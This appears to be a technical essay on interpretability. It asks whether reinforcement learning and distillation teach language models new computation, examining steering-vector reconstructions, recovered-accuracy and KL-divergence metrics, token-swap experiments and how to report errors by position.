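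The distilled models' scores of 93% to 98% on MATH500 seem hard to reconcile with the 2,048-token limit. Hu and colleagues found that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model of the same family wrote about 4,000 tokens per problem on that test, so many answers should not fit. If the grader gave credit for unfinished answers, these scores are too high and the recovered fractions for these pairs are somewhat too low.

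### One model on both sides of a cutoff

Suppose a researcher takes a recovered fraction above 90% to mean that tuning taught the model only when to use its existing skills. ORZ-32B then passes on GSM8K, with 93.6%, and fails on Hendrycks-MATH, with 49.2%. A 50% cutoff gives the same verdicts for ORZ-32B, and for ORZ-7B as well. Three of the twelve ORZ results lie between 49% and 50%, so lowering that cutoff to 49% would reverse all three verdicts. Any cutoff between 32% and 49% perfectly separates the ORZ models from the other five, but only someone who had already seen the results would know to choose one in that range.

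Part of the variation in the recovered fraction comes from the base model. The ORZ-32B hybrid solves 81.8% of problems on MATH500 and 80.6% on Hendrycks-MATH, and the tuned model solves 95.8% and 95.9%. The recovered fraction still falls from 59.8% on MATH500 to 49.2% on Hendrycks-MATH, mainly because the unsteered base model scores higher on Hendrycks-MATH (65.7%) than on MATH500 (61.1%). If it had scored 61.1% on both, the recovered fraction on Hendrycks-MATH would be 56%.

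A shortage of training questions from Hendrycks-MATH is unlikely to explain the weak result on it. Just over half of the questions used to train the vectors came from that collection, and none came from GSM8K.

ORZ-0.5B recovers 107.4% on Hendrycks-MATH because the hybrid solves 39.2% of the problems, 0.7 points more than the tuned model's 38.5%. The hybrid always picked its most probable token, while the tuned model sampled three answers per problem with some randomness, which can lower a small model's score.

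The published error ranges understate the uncertainty. The base model and the hybrid each wrote one answer per problem, so their ranges of about 0.1 points cover only differences between repeated gradings of the same answers. With 500 problems and an accuracy near 36%, the choice of problems alone gives a standard error of about 2 points, while ORZ-0.5B's total gain on MATH500 is 9.3 points. Testing all the models on the same problems removes some of this uncertainty, but a recovered fraction of 95% could easily have been 85%.

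### The version of October 2025

Venhoff and colleagues first released the work in October 2025 with a higher headline result, in which their hybrids recovered up to 91% of the gap. They drew the same conclusion about reinforcement learning, but four of the five tuned models were distilled, and the fifth was QwQ-32B. On GSM8K, the hybrid for the distilled Llama model recovered 56.1% of the gap in that version and −3.4% for the same model pair in the ICML version.

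Some of the early percentages were based on very few problems. Nasvytis (2025) reports in *Reproducibility Report for ‘Base Models Know How to Reason’* that the GSM8K test had 500 problems. The hybrid's 81.8% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B therefore means that it gained 1.8 points out of a possible 2.2, or 9 problems out of 11.

The early hybrid also relied more on the tuned model. Nasvytis describes it as trying several continuations at each token and using the tuned model's probabilities to evaluate them. It produced these continuations by steering at up to ten strengths and across five ranges of tokens. With fewer options, recovery for the Llama model fell from 56.1% to 36.8%. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the hybrid's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 89.6%, below the base model's 90.8%.

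Nasvytis, a PhD student at Stanford, could afford to reproduce only the smallest pair, on which the tuned model scored lower than its base. He did not match the published numbers. With his more lenient program for extracting answers, the base model scored 78.4%, the hybrid 59.4% and the tuned model 70.2%. The recovered fraction is then

$$\frac{59.4-78.4}{70.2-78.4}\approx 232\%,$$

although steering made the base model much worse. When tuning lowers accuracy, the formula turns a large loss into a high score. Nasvytis also found that the choice of extraction program moved the models' scores by 7 to 12 points. He did not use a language model as grader, which may explain part of the mismatch.

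The prompt also changed between the two versions. In the first version, from 2025, Venhoff and colleagues asked the base model to explain its reasoning step by step. In the ICML version, they gave it only the question, so that any reasoning would come from the vectors, but still asked the tuned models to reason step by step. The unsteered Qwen2.5-32B scored 92.6% on GSM8K in the first version and between 69% and 70% in the second.

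The prompt may not account for the whole drop, because the grading may have changed too and the Llama base model's score went up. If the prompt does account for most of it, a one-line request raises Qwen2.5-32B's score more than steering it towards R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which brought it to 78.4%. The low recovery for this pair then measures how well the vectors work and is weak evidence of what the base model can do. ORZ-32B's recovery on GSM8K would also fall, from the published 93.6% to 63%, because the hybrid's score of 95.5% would be measured from a baseline of 92.6%.

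### What the ablations rule out

Besides steering at random positions, Venhoff and colleagues ran three other ablations on ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B to compare with the full method's recovery of about 77%.

Steering with a vector for a randomly chosen kind of step cut the recovered accuracy to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the trained vectors with random directions of the same length made the base model less accurate than it was without steering, at −28% for the smaller model and −13% for the larger. Randomising both the directions and the kinds of step gave −8% and −1%, respectively.

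Pushing the base model in an arbitrary direction therefore doesn't improve it, and the strength network can't improve it without the trained vectors. But a trained vector for the wrong kind of step still gives between a quarter and a bit over a third of the full effect, so some of the benefit must come from something the vectors share, such as a general push towards the tuned model's way of writing.

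The types of step the hybrid used most are also rather basic. On MATH500, "Performing Calculations" accounted for 37% of the steered positions with ORZ-32B, and "Answer Declarations" for 28% with ORZ-0.5B. A small base model prompted with only "Q:" and "A:" may ramble or never give a final answer, so steering it to state a result could raise its score without improving its reasoning.

### What the hybrid borrows from the tuned model

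All four ablations keep the tuned model running beside the base model. It supplies the hybrid with three things.

The disagreement signal is one way the base model can get credit for a correction that depended on the tuned model's arithmetic. Suppose the base model is about to write that 7 × 8 is 54, with 56 as its second choice, and the tuned model would write 56. The disagreement is evidence that 54 is probably wrong, and a small push might be enough to move the base model to 56. A simple control would be to take the base model's second choice wherever the two models disagree, with no steering. If that recovered much of the gap, the signal would account for most of the hybrid's improvement.

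The tuned model also determines the kind of step, because the SAE runs on the tuned model's activations. This is the part that Venhoff and colleagues intend to take from the tuned model, since they claim it has learned when to take each step.

The tuned model's text also provides the training targets, since the vectors and the strength network learned to make the base model write the tuned model's next tokens. Averaging the base model's own activations gives a direction that the model already uses, but a trained vector can be any direction that has the right effect, including one that never occurs in the base model's normal activity.

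Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors, added at a few tokens, can't carry enough information to encode correct answers. The ORZ hybrids steered about 5% to 12% of tokens. The pairs with more steering recovered less accuracy, so the amount of steering doesn't explain the results.

Counting bits doesn't settle the matter, though. With 10 kinds of step and steering at 12% of tokens, the choice of where to steer and how carries up to

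$$H(0.12)+0.12\log_2 10\approx 0.53+0.40=0.93\text{ bits per token},$$

where $H(0.12)$ is the information in a yes-or-no signal that is "yes" 12% of the time. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, that makes about 930 bits, while a three-digit number takes only 10. The better argument for their position is that a vector for "calculation" has no obvious way to indicate which digit comes next. That argument is weaker against the disagreement signal, which only has to rule out the base model's first choice.

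Venhoff and colleagues concede that low recovery on the distilled models could reflect either changed reasoning steps or poor optimisation of the vectors. They are less careful in their summary for general readers, where they write that the failure means training had taught these models "genuinely new skills".

Their abstract also cites the vectors' much lower training loss for the ORZ models as independent support. But the hybrids use these same vectors, so poor optimisation would both raise the loss and lower the recovery. The loss is also a cross-entropy, so it depends partly on how unpredictable the tuned model's text is. If distilled models write less predictable text, their loss would be higher even with equally good vectors.

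### Small weight changes

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes a model's weights by adding a simple matrix to each existing one. At rank 1, the smallest possible, a layer's matrix $W$ becomes $W+b\,a^{\top}$, and its output for an input $x$ is

$$Wx+(a\cdot x)\,b.$$

The adapter measures how far the input points along $a$ and adds that amount of $b$ to the output.

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter for each of the 448 attention and MLP matrices in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained on 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table compares the adapted model with a model trained by updating all the weights. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

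| Test | Starting model | Rank-1 LoRA | All weights tuned | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 72.7% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 89.9% |

These are supervised models, trained on a stronger model's reasoning, and they recover far more than the distilled hybrids' 8.5%. The comparison isn't fair, because the starting model had already been instruction-tuned and the training set was small. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 72.7% is 8 extra problems out of 11.

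It is debatable whether the adapted model counts as a base-derived reconstruction. The adapters contain less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model they modify, and Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that small changes can elicit most of the new ability. But 0.03% of 32 billion parameters is still almost 10 million, and each adapter adds a rule that the original network lacked, which is to write $b$ when the input points along $a$. The original model may already use both directions, but the link between them is new. Under the distinction between directions and computations, even a small LoRA therefore adds computation. Ward and colleagues also tried steering with single adapter directions, but the results were inconclusive. They needed more than 50 times the normal strength to see an effect, and at that strength the model tended to backtrack.

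The less training changes a model, the stronger the evidence that the tuned model uses mechanisms the base model already had. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen2.5 model with 8 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K while training only 13 parameters, or 26 bytes. The 91% is an accuracy rather than a recovered fraction, so its meaning depends on the starting score. On harder tests, they kept 90% of the improvement while training a thousandth as many parameters. The model can't have learned arithmetic from 26 bytes of new information. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same performance, which fits the contrast between ORZ and the distilled models.

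A fixed steering vector is an even stricter test, because it adds the same numbers whatever the input. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train only such vectors, and the resulting models matched fully trained ones on standard mathematics tests. Unlike the hybrids, this experiment didn't rely on a tuned model to trigger the steering or write the training targets. The result also complicates the idea that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to reason, because a fixed vector contains no rule about timing. The model's existing layers must determine when the vector has an effect.

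*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), which examines similarly trained vectors, describes the common view that steering vectors strengthen computations the model already performs. The bias-only experiments covered only a narrow range of training settings, and other tasks may need changes that a fixed vector can't make.

### Why accuracy and KL can disagree

Accuracy depends only on the final answer, while KL divergence depends on every prediction along the way. A hybrid that solves a problem correctly but by a different method from the tuned model will have a high KL divergence. The divergence can also be low when the answer is wrong, because the hybrid may match the tuned model almost everywhere but make a mistake at one important step.

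Decoding can widen the difference. Suppose that at a decisive token the tuned model gives the correct choice a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.4, with the rest on one wrong choice. If a hybrid raises the correct choice to 0.49, a program that always takes the most probable token still writes the wrong one. At 0.51 it writes the correct one, and the recovered accuracy jumps from 0% to 100%. The KL barely notices:

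| Model | Probability of the correct token | KL(P‖Q) in nats | KL recovered | Accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.40 | 0.551 | 0% | 0% |
| Hybrid A | 0.49 | 0.384 | 30% | 0% |
| Hybrid B | 0.51 | 0.352 | 36% | 100% |

The Venhoff hybrids decode in this way, so small shifts in probability can count for a lot in their scores.

The choice of test also matters more for accuracy. When Ward and colleagues removed all the attention adapters from their model, it retained 87% of the adapters' gain on MATH500, 50% on AIME 2024 and 28% on GPQA-Diamond. When they removed the MLP adapters instead, the figures were 13%, −38% and 17%. They also used KL to rank single adapters and layers, and found the largest effects in MLP adapters and in the middle to late layers. The MLP adapters matter more by both measures, but a KL ranking alone would not have shown that the attention adapters matter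 much more for the science questions in GPQA-Diamond than for MATH500.

KL recovery cannot exceed 100%, because no reconstruction is closer to the tuned model than the tuned model itself, but recovered accuracy or reward can. For example, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) fitted steering vectors, without using the rewards, to copy the outputs of image and video models trained with reinforcement learning. The vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain in reward for six image models, and on one quality score for video they exceeded the trained model's gain. An inexact copy can do this because errors in the outputs can raise a reward as well as lower it.

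The same experiments include a check that could also be applied to the language-model hybrids. Two models with equal accuracy may solve different problems, so the experimenters looked at the image prompts that the base model failed and the trained model solved. The steered model solved 91.4% of these on one test and 75.3% on another. The trained model solved 93.3% and 71.6% when it was rerun with a different random seed, so the steered model reproduced the trained model's successes about as often as the rerun did.

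## Errors at particular positions in long reasoning

A mean over all the tokens of a long answer can hide large errors at a few important positions. Suppose two reconstructions of a tuned model both have a mean KL of 0.01 nats per token on an answer of 8,000 tokens. Reconstruction A is off by 0.01 nats at every position, roughly the difference between a 50–50 choice and a 57–43 one. Reconstruction B matches the tuned model exactly except at 8 positions, where it is off by 10 nats. If the tuned model is certain to write a particular token at one of those positions, B gives that token a probability of about 1 in 22,000. If those are the 8 points where the tuned model starts checking its work or trying another method, B will almost never do either.

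The mean KL divergence also falls as an answer gets longer, if the added tokens are routine text that the reconstruction gets right. A reconstruction that is off by 2 nats at each of 8 decisions and exact everywhere else has a mean of 0.016 nats over 1,000 tokens and 0.002 nats over 8,000.

### From single tokens to whole answers

A model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its next-token probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives the chain rule for KL:

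$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{1:T}\,\|\,Q_{1:T})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text the tuned model has written before position $t$. The KL between whole answers is the sum of the expected per-token KLs, so 0.01 nats per token over 8,000 tokens adds up to 80 nats for both A and B.

Pinsker's inequality converts this total into a limit on accuracy. For any event, the probabilities under two distributions differ by at most the square root of half their KL. Solving the problem is such an event, so

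$$\left|A_{\text{tuned}}-A_{\text{reconstruction}}\right|\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{1:T}\,\|\,Q_{1:T})}.$$

To guarantee a difference of at most 5 points, the total KL divergence must not exceed $2\times 0.05^2=0.005$ nats. Over 8,000 tokens, that is about $6\times10^{-7}$ nats per token, or 1/16,000 of the mean for A and B. Above a total of 2 nats, or 0.00025 per token, the upper limit on the difference exceeds 100 points, so any difference is possible.

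A total KL below 0.005 nats is enough for the guarantee, but a reconstruction can keep its accuracy with a higher total. One that always wrote "Thus" where the tuned model writes "So" would have an enormous KL and might solve just as many problems. Hu and colleagues saw something similar when they removed the "wait" features from their adapters. When errors are hundredths of a nat per token, we can't determine from the total KL how many problems a reconstruction will solve.

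### Where reinforcement learning changes the predictions

In *Sparse but Critical*, the tuned model that agreed with its base at more than 83% of positions was trained with a reinforcement-learning recipe called DAPO. The Qwen Pilot Team also examined SimpleRL, another version of Qwen2.5-32B trained by reinforcement learning. DAPO lets the model raise the probability of unlikely tokens more freely and doesn't penalize it for moving away from the base model, while SimpleRL has stricter limits. On SimpleRL's answers to AIME 2024, the JS divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 98% of positions.

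The models sampled from truncated distributions, which kept only the most probable tokens that together held at least 70% of the probability, and the team computed these figures from the same truncated distributions. If one model gives a token 0.99 and the other gives it 0.71, both truncated distributions contain only that token and JS is zero, although the full distributions could differ by about 0.3 nats of KL. The team repeated the calculation with estimates of the full distributions and still found near-zero JS at the vast majority of positions, so truncation does not explain the sparsity.

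Near-zero KL values can still add up over a long answer. If 83% of the positions in an 8,000-token answer had a KL of 0.001 nats each, they would contribute 6.6 nats. That is more than three times the 2 nats at which Pinsker's inequality stops giving a useful bound on the total variation distance between the two models' distributions over answers.

Average divergence was highest near the start of the answers, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. The team links the early peak to the choice of an approach, and the late rise to answer formatting and the decision to stop. Individual answers varied widely, with large divergences scattered throughout. The early peak fits the result from the Gemma chat model, where base activations did the most damage over the first nine tokens.

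Supervised tuning changed many more positions. When the team trained the same base model on 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1, divergence was higher across the entire answer. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found a similar contrast when they trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions with reinforcement learning and with supervised tuning. On MATH500, the mean KL from the base model was 0.084 after reinforcement learning and 0.372 after one form of supervised tuning. Accuracy rose from 60.4% to 87.8% with reinforcement learning and to 77.2% with that form of supervised tuning. Reinforcement learning produced the larger gain with less than a quarter of the divergence, so mean KL is a poor guide to how much a change matters.

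For one sample question, Huan and colleagues also counted the tokens whose rank shifted between the base and tuned models, and found 15 in the reinforcement-learning model's answer and 390 in a supervised model's. The supervised model's shifted tokens include many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively", so its answer was probably much longer, and the proportions of shifted tokens may differ less than the counts.

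### Swapping tokens between the models

The Qwen Pilot Team's token-swap experiments test whether the few positions where the base and tuned models diverge account for the tuned model's gain in accuracy. In the forward direction, the base model generates the answer. Before each token, the program computes the JS divergence between the two models' distributions and, if it exceeds a threshold, draws the token from the tuned model instead. After a set number of these interventions, the base model finishes alone. In the reverse direction, the models switch roles. The table gives the number of interventions that brought the generating model to about the other model's accuracy on AIME 2024, with 32 answers per problem and at most 8,000 tokens per answer. A token counts as changed if it differs from the one the generating model would have produced.

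| Writer | Interrupting model | JS threshold | Interruptions | Tokens changed | Share changed | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 0.03 | 75 | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 0.05 | 51 | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 0.08 | 410 | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 0.06 | 258 | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

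Swapping a few dozen SimpleRL tokens into the base model's output raised its accuracy to SimpleRL's, and swapping a few dozen base tokens into SimpleRL's output removed that accuracy. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so the gain does not depend on a single token. The base tokens that spoiled the tuned models' answers were mostly plausible, and a human reader would often have considered them equivalent to the tokens they replaced.

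The team also swapped tokens at random positions, with DAPO as the interrupting model, and accuracy rose only slowly. This control is weaker than it looks because the two models agree at most positions, so most random swaps change nothing. A stricter control would change the same number of tokens at the same divergent positions but take the replacements from another source, such as the base model's second choice.

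A small share of positions therefore accounts for most of the gain, but the experiment does not show whether base features can explain the choices at those positions. The tuned model supplies every replacement after reading the whole answer so far, and the program also needs it to decide when to interrupt. The table could look the same whether training added a new circuit for spotting errors or taught the model to use an existing one.

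*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme version of the experiment, in which an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model supplied about 8% of the tokens and a 0.6-billion-parameter base model wrote the rest. With this help, the small model recovered most of the larger model's reasoning performance and did better than the tuned model of its own size. This hardly shows that the small model already contained the mechanisms of a model 13 times its size. To connect token swaps with base features, a researcher could take the replacement tokens from a base-derived reconstruction at the same positions and measure how much of the accuracy gain remains.

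### Tokens the base model had already considered

The Qwen Pilot Team also checked how the base model ranked the tuned models' top tokens at positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, its cutoff for high divergence. Over 80% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions, and over 90% of SimpleRL's, were among the base model's top three. About 30% were already the base model's top token. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. The team concludes that reinforcement learning mostly shifts probability among tokens that were already plausible under the base model.

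This is good evidence that the base model already ranked these tokens highly, but much weaker evidence about the computation that chooses among them. After a line of algebra, a base model's top three tokens might be "So", "Thus" and "Wait" whether or not the line is correct. If a tuned model moves "Wait" to the top only after a mistake, it has learned something that can't be seen in the base model's ranking. Choosing one of three tokens at each of 280 positions can take up to $280\log_2 3\approx 444$ bits, so a short list of candidates leaves much of the choice still to be made.

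The rare exceptions could also matter. In an answer with 300 high-divergence positions, 5% would be 15 tokens, and on AIME 2025, changing 13 tokens per answer was enough to raise the base model to SimpleRL's accuracy.

How often training promotes unlikely tokens depends on the method, according to the team's summary of *Sparse but Critical*. Supervised tuning did so more often than DAPO. *Rebellious Student* (2026) applies the same JS test to RLRT, a form of reinforcement learning designed to encourage exploration. RLRT made tokens with a base probability below 0.001 the top choice over ten times as often as the two methods it was compared with. The top-three result therefore comes from particular training recipes and can't be assumed to hold for reinforcement learning in general.

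### Finding the pivotal tokens

Researchers often look for pivotal positions by measuring the model's own uncertainty. The entropy of a next-token distribution,

$$H(P)=-\sum_x P(x)\ln P(x),$$

is zero when the model is certain and $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, when it is evenly split between two tokens. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured it for more than a million tokens of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672. The most uncertain positions tended to hold words that connect or redirect the argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "wait". The most certain ones completed words and mathematical expressions.

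Wang and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning with updates from only the 20% of tokens where the model was most uncertain. This worked about as well as updating on all tokens for Qwen3-8B, and better for the 32-billion-parameter model, by 7.7 points on AIME 2024 and 11.0 on AIME 2025. Training on only the other 80% gave much worse results. In a separate run with a 14-billion-parameter model, the base and trained models still shared 86.7% of their most uncertain positions at the end of training, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

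However, two models can both be uncertain at a position without disagreeing, for example if each is split evenly between "So" and "Thus". The Qwen Pilot Team found that SimpleRL's changes were concentrated where the base model was uncertain, while DAPO also overturned some of the base model's confident predictions, which a search for positions with high base-model entropy would miss.

Shen and colleagues measure disagreement on text that the base model wrote, using the cross-entropy between the two models' distributions. This score includes the base model's own entropy as well as the KL divergence, so two identical 50–50 distributions score 0.693 even though they don't disagree. The strong overlap they report between high-disagreement and high-entropy positions is therefore partly a result of how the score is defined. Words related to planning made up 1.9% of all tokens and 14.1% of the top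 1% by disagreement, but they made up 15.8% of the top 1% by base entropy alone, so finding them did not require the second model.

Their score adds some information about failure. They averaged it over each answer's 100 highest-scoring tokens and measured how often a wrong answer scored higher than a right one. On MATH500, this happened in 77.3% of pairs, compared with 71.8% with base entropy.

A more direct approach is to replace a token and see whether the final answer changes. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) starts from correct answers that the model generated by always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the method substitutes each of the next most probable tokens and lets the model finish. The original token is critical if every reasonable alternative leads to a wrong answer. This identifies critical positions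 without comparing two models, but only in correct answers.

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar replacement test to check methods that need less compute. In 500 answers, both of its estimates of a token's effect on the outcome found more of the decisive tokens than entropy did. The test uses only one continuation per replacement. Almost any edit can change how a long chain of reasoning continues, so some tokens will look decisive only because that continuation happened to go wrong.

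*Finding the Cracks* (2026) looks for the tokens where a model goes wrong. It rephrases the question and checks where the model would then strongly prefer a different token. Replacing the tokens it selected improved accuracy significantly more than replacing random ones.

### Tracing a high-KL token to features

Once researchers have found an important position, they can ask which features account for the difference there. Jacob and Santiago, two participants in a research training programme led by Neel Nanda, tried this on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They trained a difference-SAE with about 18,000 features at layer 13, then picked a position with a high KL between the models. For each feature direction $v$, they calculated how the KL would respond to a small push on the base model's activation:

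$$a_v=\left.\frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q_{\lambda,v}\,\|\,P\big)\right|_{\lambda=0}.$$

Here $Q_{\lambda,v}$ is the base model's distribution after adding $\lambda v$ to its activation, and $P$ is the chat model's distribution. The feature with the most negative $a_v$ moves the base model's distribution towards the chat model's fastest.

The main example is an inappropriate request that involves translating a phrase. At one point in the chat model's reply, the next word was "you", but the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. The base model translated the phrase 92% of the time when it continued after the quotation mark, and 71% of the time when it continued after "you". Steering with the selected feature raised the base model's probability for "you" to 0.9, but cut the KL at that position by only 50%.

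Jacob and Santiago call their findings preliminary. The 50% figure comes from the best of thousands of features, which was chosen and tested on the same piece of text. The slope $a_v$ describes the effect of a very small push, while steering needs a large one. As with any difference-SAE, the directions need not be base features.

A second feature appeared at several high-KL positions where the chat model made the word "concerns" less likely, so they guessed that the feature suppresses the word. They tested this in a new context with a hybrid model that used base layers up to layer 13 and chat layers above. The hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 attempts, and steering with the feature cut the rate to 2%. Tuning can evidently make words less likely as well as more likely, so a search only for added behaviour would miss such changes.

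For reasoning models, the nearest equivalent is *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025), which studies the distilled Llama model that Ward and colleagues used to study backtracking. It uses crosscoders to find a small set of features that raise or lower the probability of "wait". Intervening on many of these features produced distinct kinds of reasoning, such as starting again, recalling earlier knowledge or double-checking. However, it selects positions by the word "wait" rather than by high KL divergence. Applying the high-KL method to a model trained by reinforcement learning, with a dictionary from its base model, would test more directly whether base features explain the decisions that matter.

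### Errors that carry forward

If the tuned model samples the text, the chain rule implies that the sum of the per-token $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ under teacher forcing equals, on average, the KL between whole answers, so the reconstruction doesn't have to generate any text. Measuring $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ between whole answers requires text generated by the reconstruction.

Teacher forcing on the tuned model's text doesn't show how the reconstruction behaves after it departs from that text. Suppose an 8,000-token answer contains 100 decisions. The tuned model always chooses correctly and solves every problem. The reconstruction gives the correct choice a probability of 0.99 each time and matches the tuned model everywhere else. Its mean KL is only 0.00013 nats per token, and the two models have the same top token at every position.

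If the reconstruction samples its text and can't recover from a wrong choice, it solves $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, of the problems. If it recovers from nine wrong choices in ten, it solves about 90%. If it always takes the most probable token instead of sampling, it never makes a wrong choice. The teacher-forced numbers are identical in all three cases. The total KL is about 1 nat, for which Pinsker's inequality allows a drop of up to 71 points. The 63-point drop in the first case is not far from that limit.

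The reverse swaps suggest that tuned models don't recover easily either. SimpleRL's accuracy fell to the base model's even though it wrote all but a few dozen tokens of each answer. Free generation can also reveal failures that are rare in finished text, such as the endless repetition in some answers from Hu and colleagues' adapters.

A researcher can combine the two kinds of test by giving the reconstruction the first part of a tuned model's answer and having it write the rest. Repeating this from later and later starting points shows where the reconstruction's chance of success rises. If it rises sharply between two starting points, the tuned model's text between them contains a step the reconstruction often gets wrong.

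### Reporting errors by position

A third reconstruction, C, is off by 0.1 nats at 800 of the 8,000 positions and exact elsewhere. The table compares it with A and B from the start of this section.

| Measure | A: 0.01 nats everywhere | C: 0.1 nats at 800 positions | B: 10 nats at 8 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean KL | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Median KL | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 99th percentile | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 |
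| KL-weighted mean | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Share of total KL in the worst 1% of positions | 1% | 10% | 100% |

Percentiles separate A from C, but the 99th percentile misses B's errors because they affect only 0.1% of positions. The KL-weighted mean, $\sum_t k_t^2/\sum_t k_t$ for per-token values $k_t$, reveals B's errors because it weights each error by its own size. A single extreme token can dominate it, however, so it needs to be reported with the ordinary mean. Shen and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when values are evenly spread and approaches 1 when a few positions account for nearly all of the total. In their results, it averaged 0.936 over six mathematics tests. The coefficient measures how concentrated the disagreement is, but not how large it is.

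The recovered fraction is already a weighted average. If $g_t$ is the baseline's gap at position $t$ and $r_t$ the reconstruction's, then

$$1-\frac{\sum_t r_t}{\sum_t g_t}=\frac{\sum_t g_t\,(1-r_t/g_t)}{\sum_t g_t},$$

where positions with $g_t=0$ contribute only their error $-r_t$ to the numerator. Thousands of easy positions can't inflate the score, because they have little weight. But the weight follows the size of the difference between the models and not its importance for the answer. A reconstruction could earn most of its score by learning when to write "wait".

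A more direct approach is to score pivotal positions separately, reporting the residual gap once for tokens whose replacement changes the outcome and once for all other tokens. Free generation is still necessary because only it measures how many problems the reconstruction solves, but a drop in accuracy alone does not show where the error occurred.

Separate scores are easy to distort if the researcher picks the positions after seeing the results. Any reconstruction looks bad on the 1% of positions where its error is largest, and choosing positions where it did well would be just as misleading. Chance can also produce convincing examples. If a researcher samples 10 continuations from each of 1,000 positions, and each continuation has a 50% chance of success, about one position will show ten failures by luck alone and look like a point from which the model cannot recover.

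Thresholds and stopping points leave similar room for choice. The Qwen Pilot Team's swapping experiments used JS thresholds from 0.002 to 0.1, depending on the models, the test and the direction. The number of swaps "needed" is the number at which a noisy accuracy curve reaches its target, so a lucky fluctuation can lower it. A researcher can guard against both problems by fixing the threshold and the number of swaps on one set of problems and measuring accuracy on another. Likewise, a researcher testing a reconstruction should use the base and tuned models to identify the pivotal positions before looking at the reconstruction's errors.

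## Whether a remaining gap shows new computation

Suppose a researcher has fixed the text, the baseline and the pivotal positions in advance, and the reconstruction still predicts differently from the tuned model. The argument from there to a new computation runs as follows:

1. The reconstruction uses only base-model features.
2. It leaves an output gap above the cutoff.
3. No better account of the tuned model in base features exists.
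4. So the tuned model computes something that the base model does not.

Few published reconstructions use only base features. Even when the base dictionary is frozen, the feature strengths come from the tuned model. The hybrids of Venhoff and colleagues also use the tuned model at every token. For *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a single SAE on activations pooled from a starting model and its reinforcement-learning checkpoints, so a feature in their dictionary may come from any of these models.

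Such borrowing only partly weakens the argument. A reconstruction that may borrow from the tuned model can do everything a purely base-derived one can, so if the best possible reconstruction that borrows leaves a gap, the best base-derived one leaves a gap at least as large. Borrowing does undermine the opposite conclusion, that a small gap means tuning added nothing.

The gap also has to be larger than chance would produce. Most studies compare one base model with one tuned model. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) is stricter and requires a difference between base and tuned models to exceed the variation between tuning runs with different random seeds. By the same logic, if two runs of the same training differ from each other as much as a reconstruction differs from either, the gap may reflect only random variation between runs.

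### A gap without a new feature

The last layer of a language model gives every token a score, its logit. The model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Suppose tuning does nothing but double every logit. If the base model gives two candidate tokens logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119. Doubling makes the logits 4 and 0 and the probabilities 0.982 and 0.018. The KL divergence from the tuned model to the base model is then

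$$0.982\ln\frac{0.982}{0.881}+0.018\ln\frac{0.018}{0.119}\approx 0.107-0.034=0.073\text{ nats}.$$

The total over 1,000 such positions is 73 nats, although tuning added no feature and had the same effect as halving the sampling temperature. A researcher can rule out a temperature change as the explanation for a gap by fitting a single multiplier to the base model's logits before measuring the gap.

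Reinforcement learning does more than double the logits. Du and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, but got right after training. Doubling the logits doesn't change the most probable token, so it can't produce this improvement if both versions decode this way. With random sampling, the original model solved these problems in 23.5% of single attempts on average, and it solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Du and colleagues conclude that training mainly made successful answers more likely.

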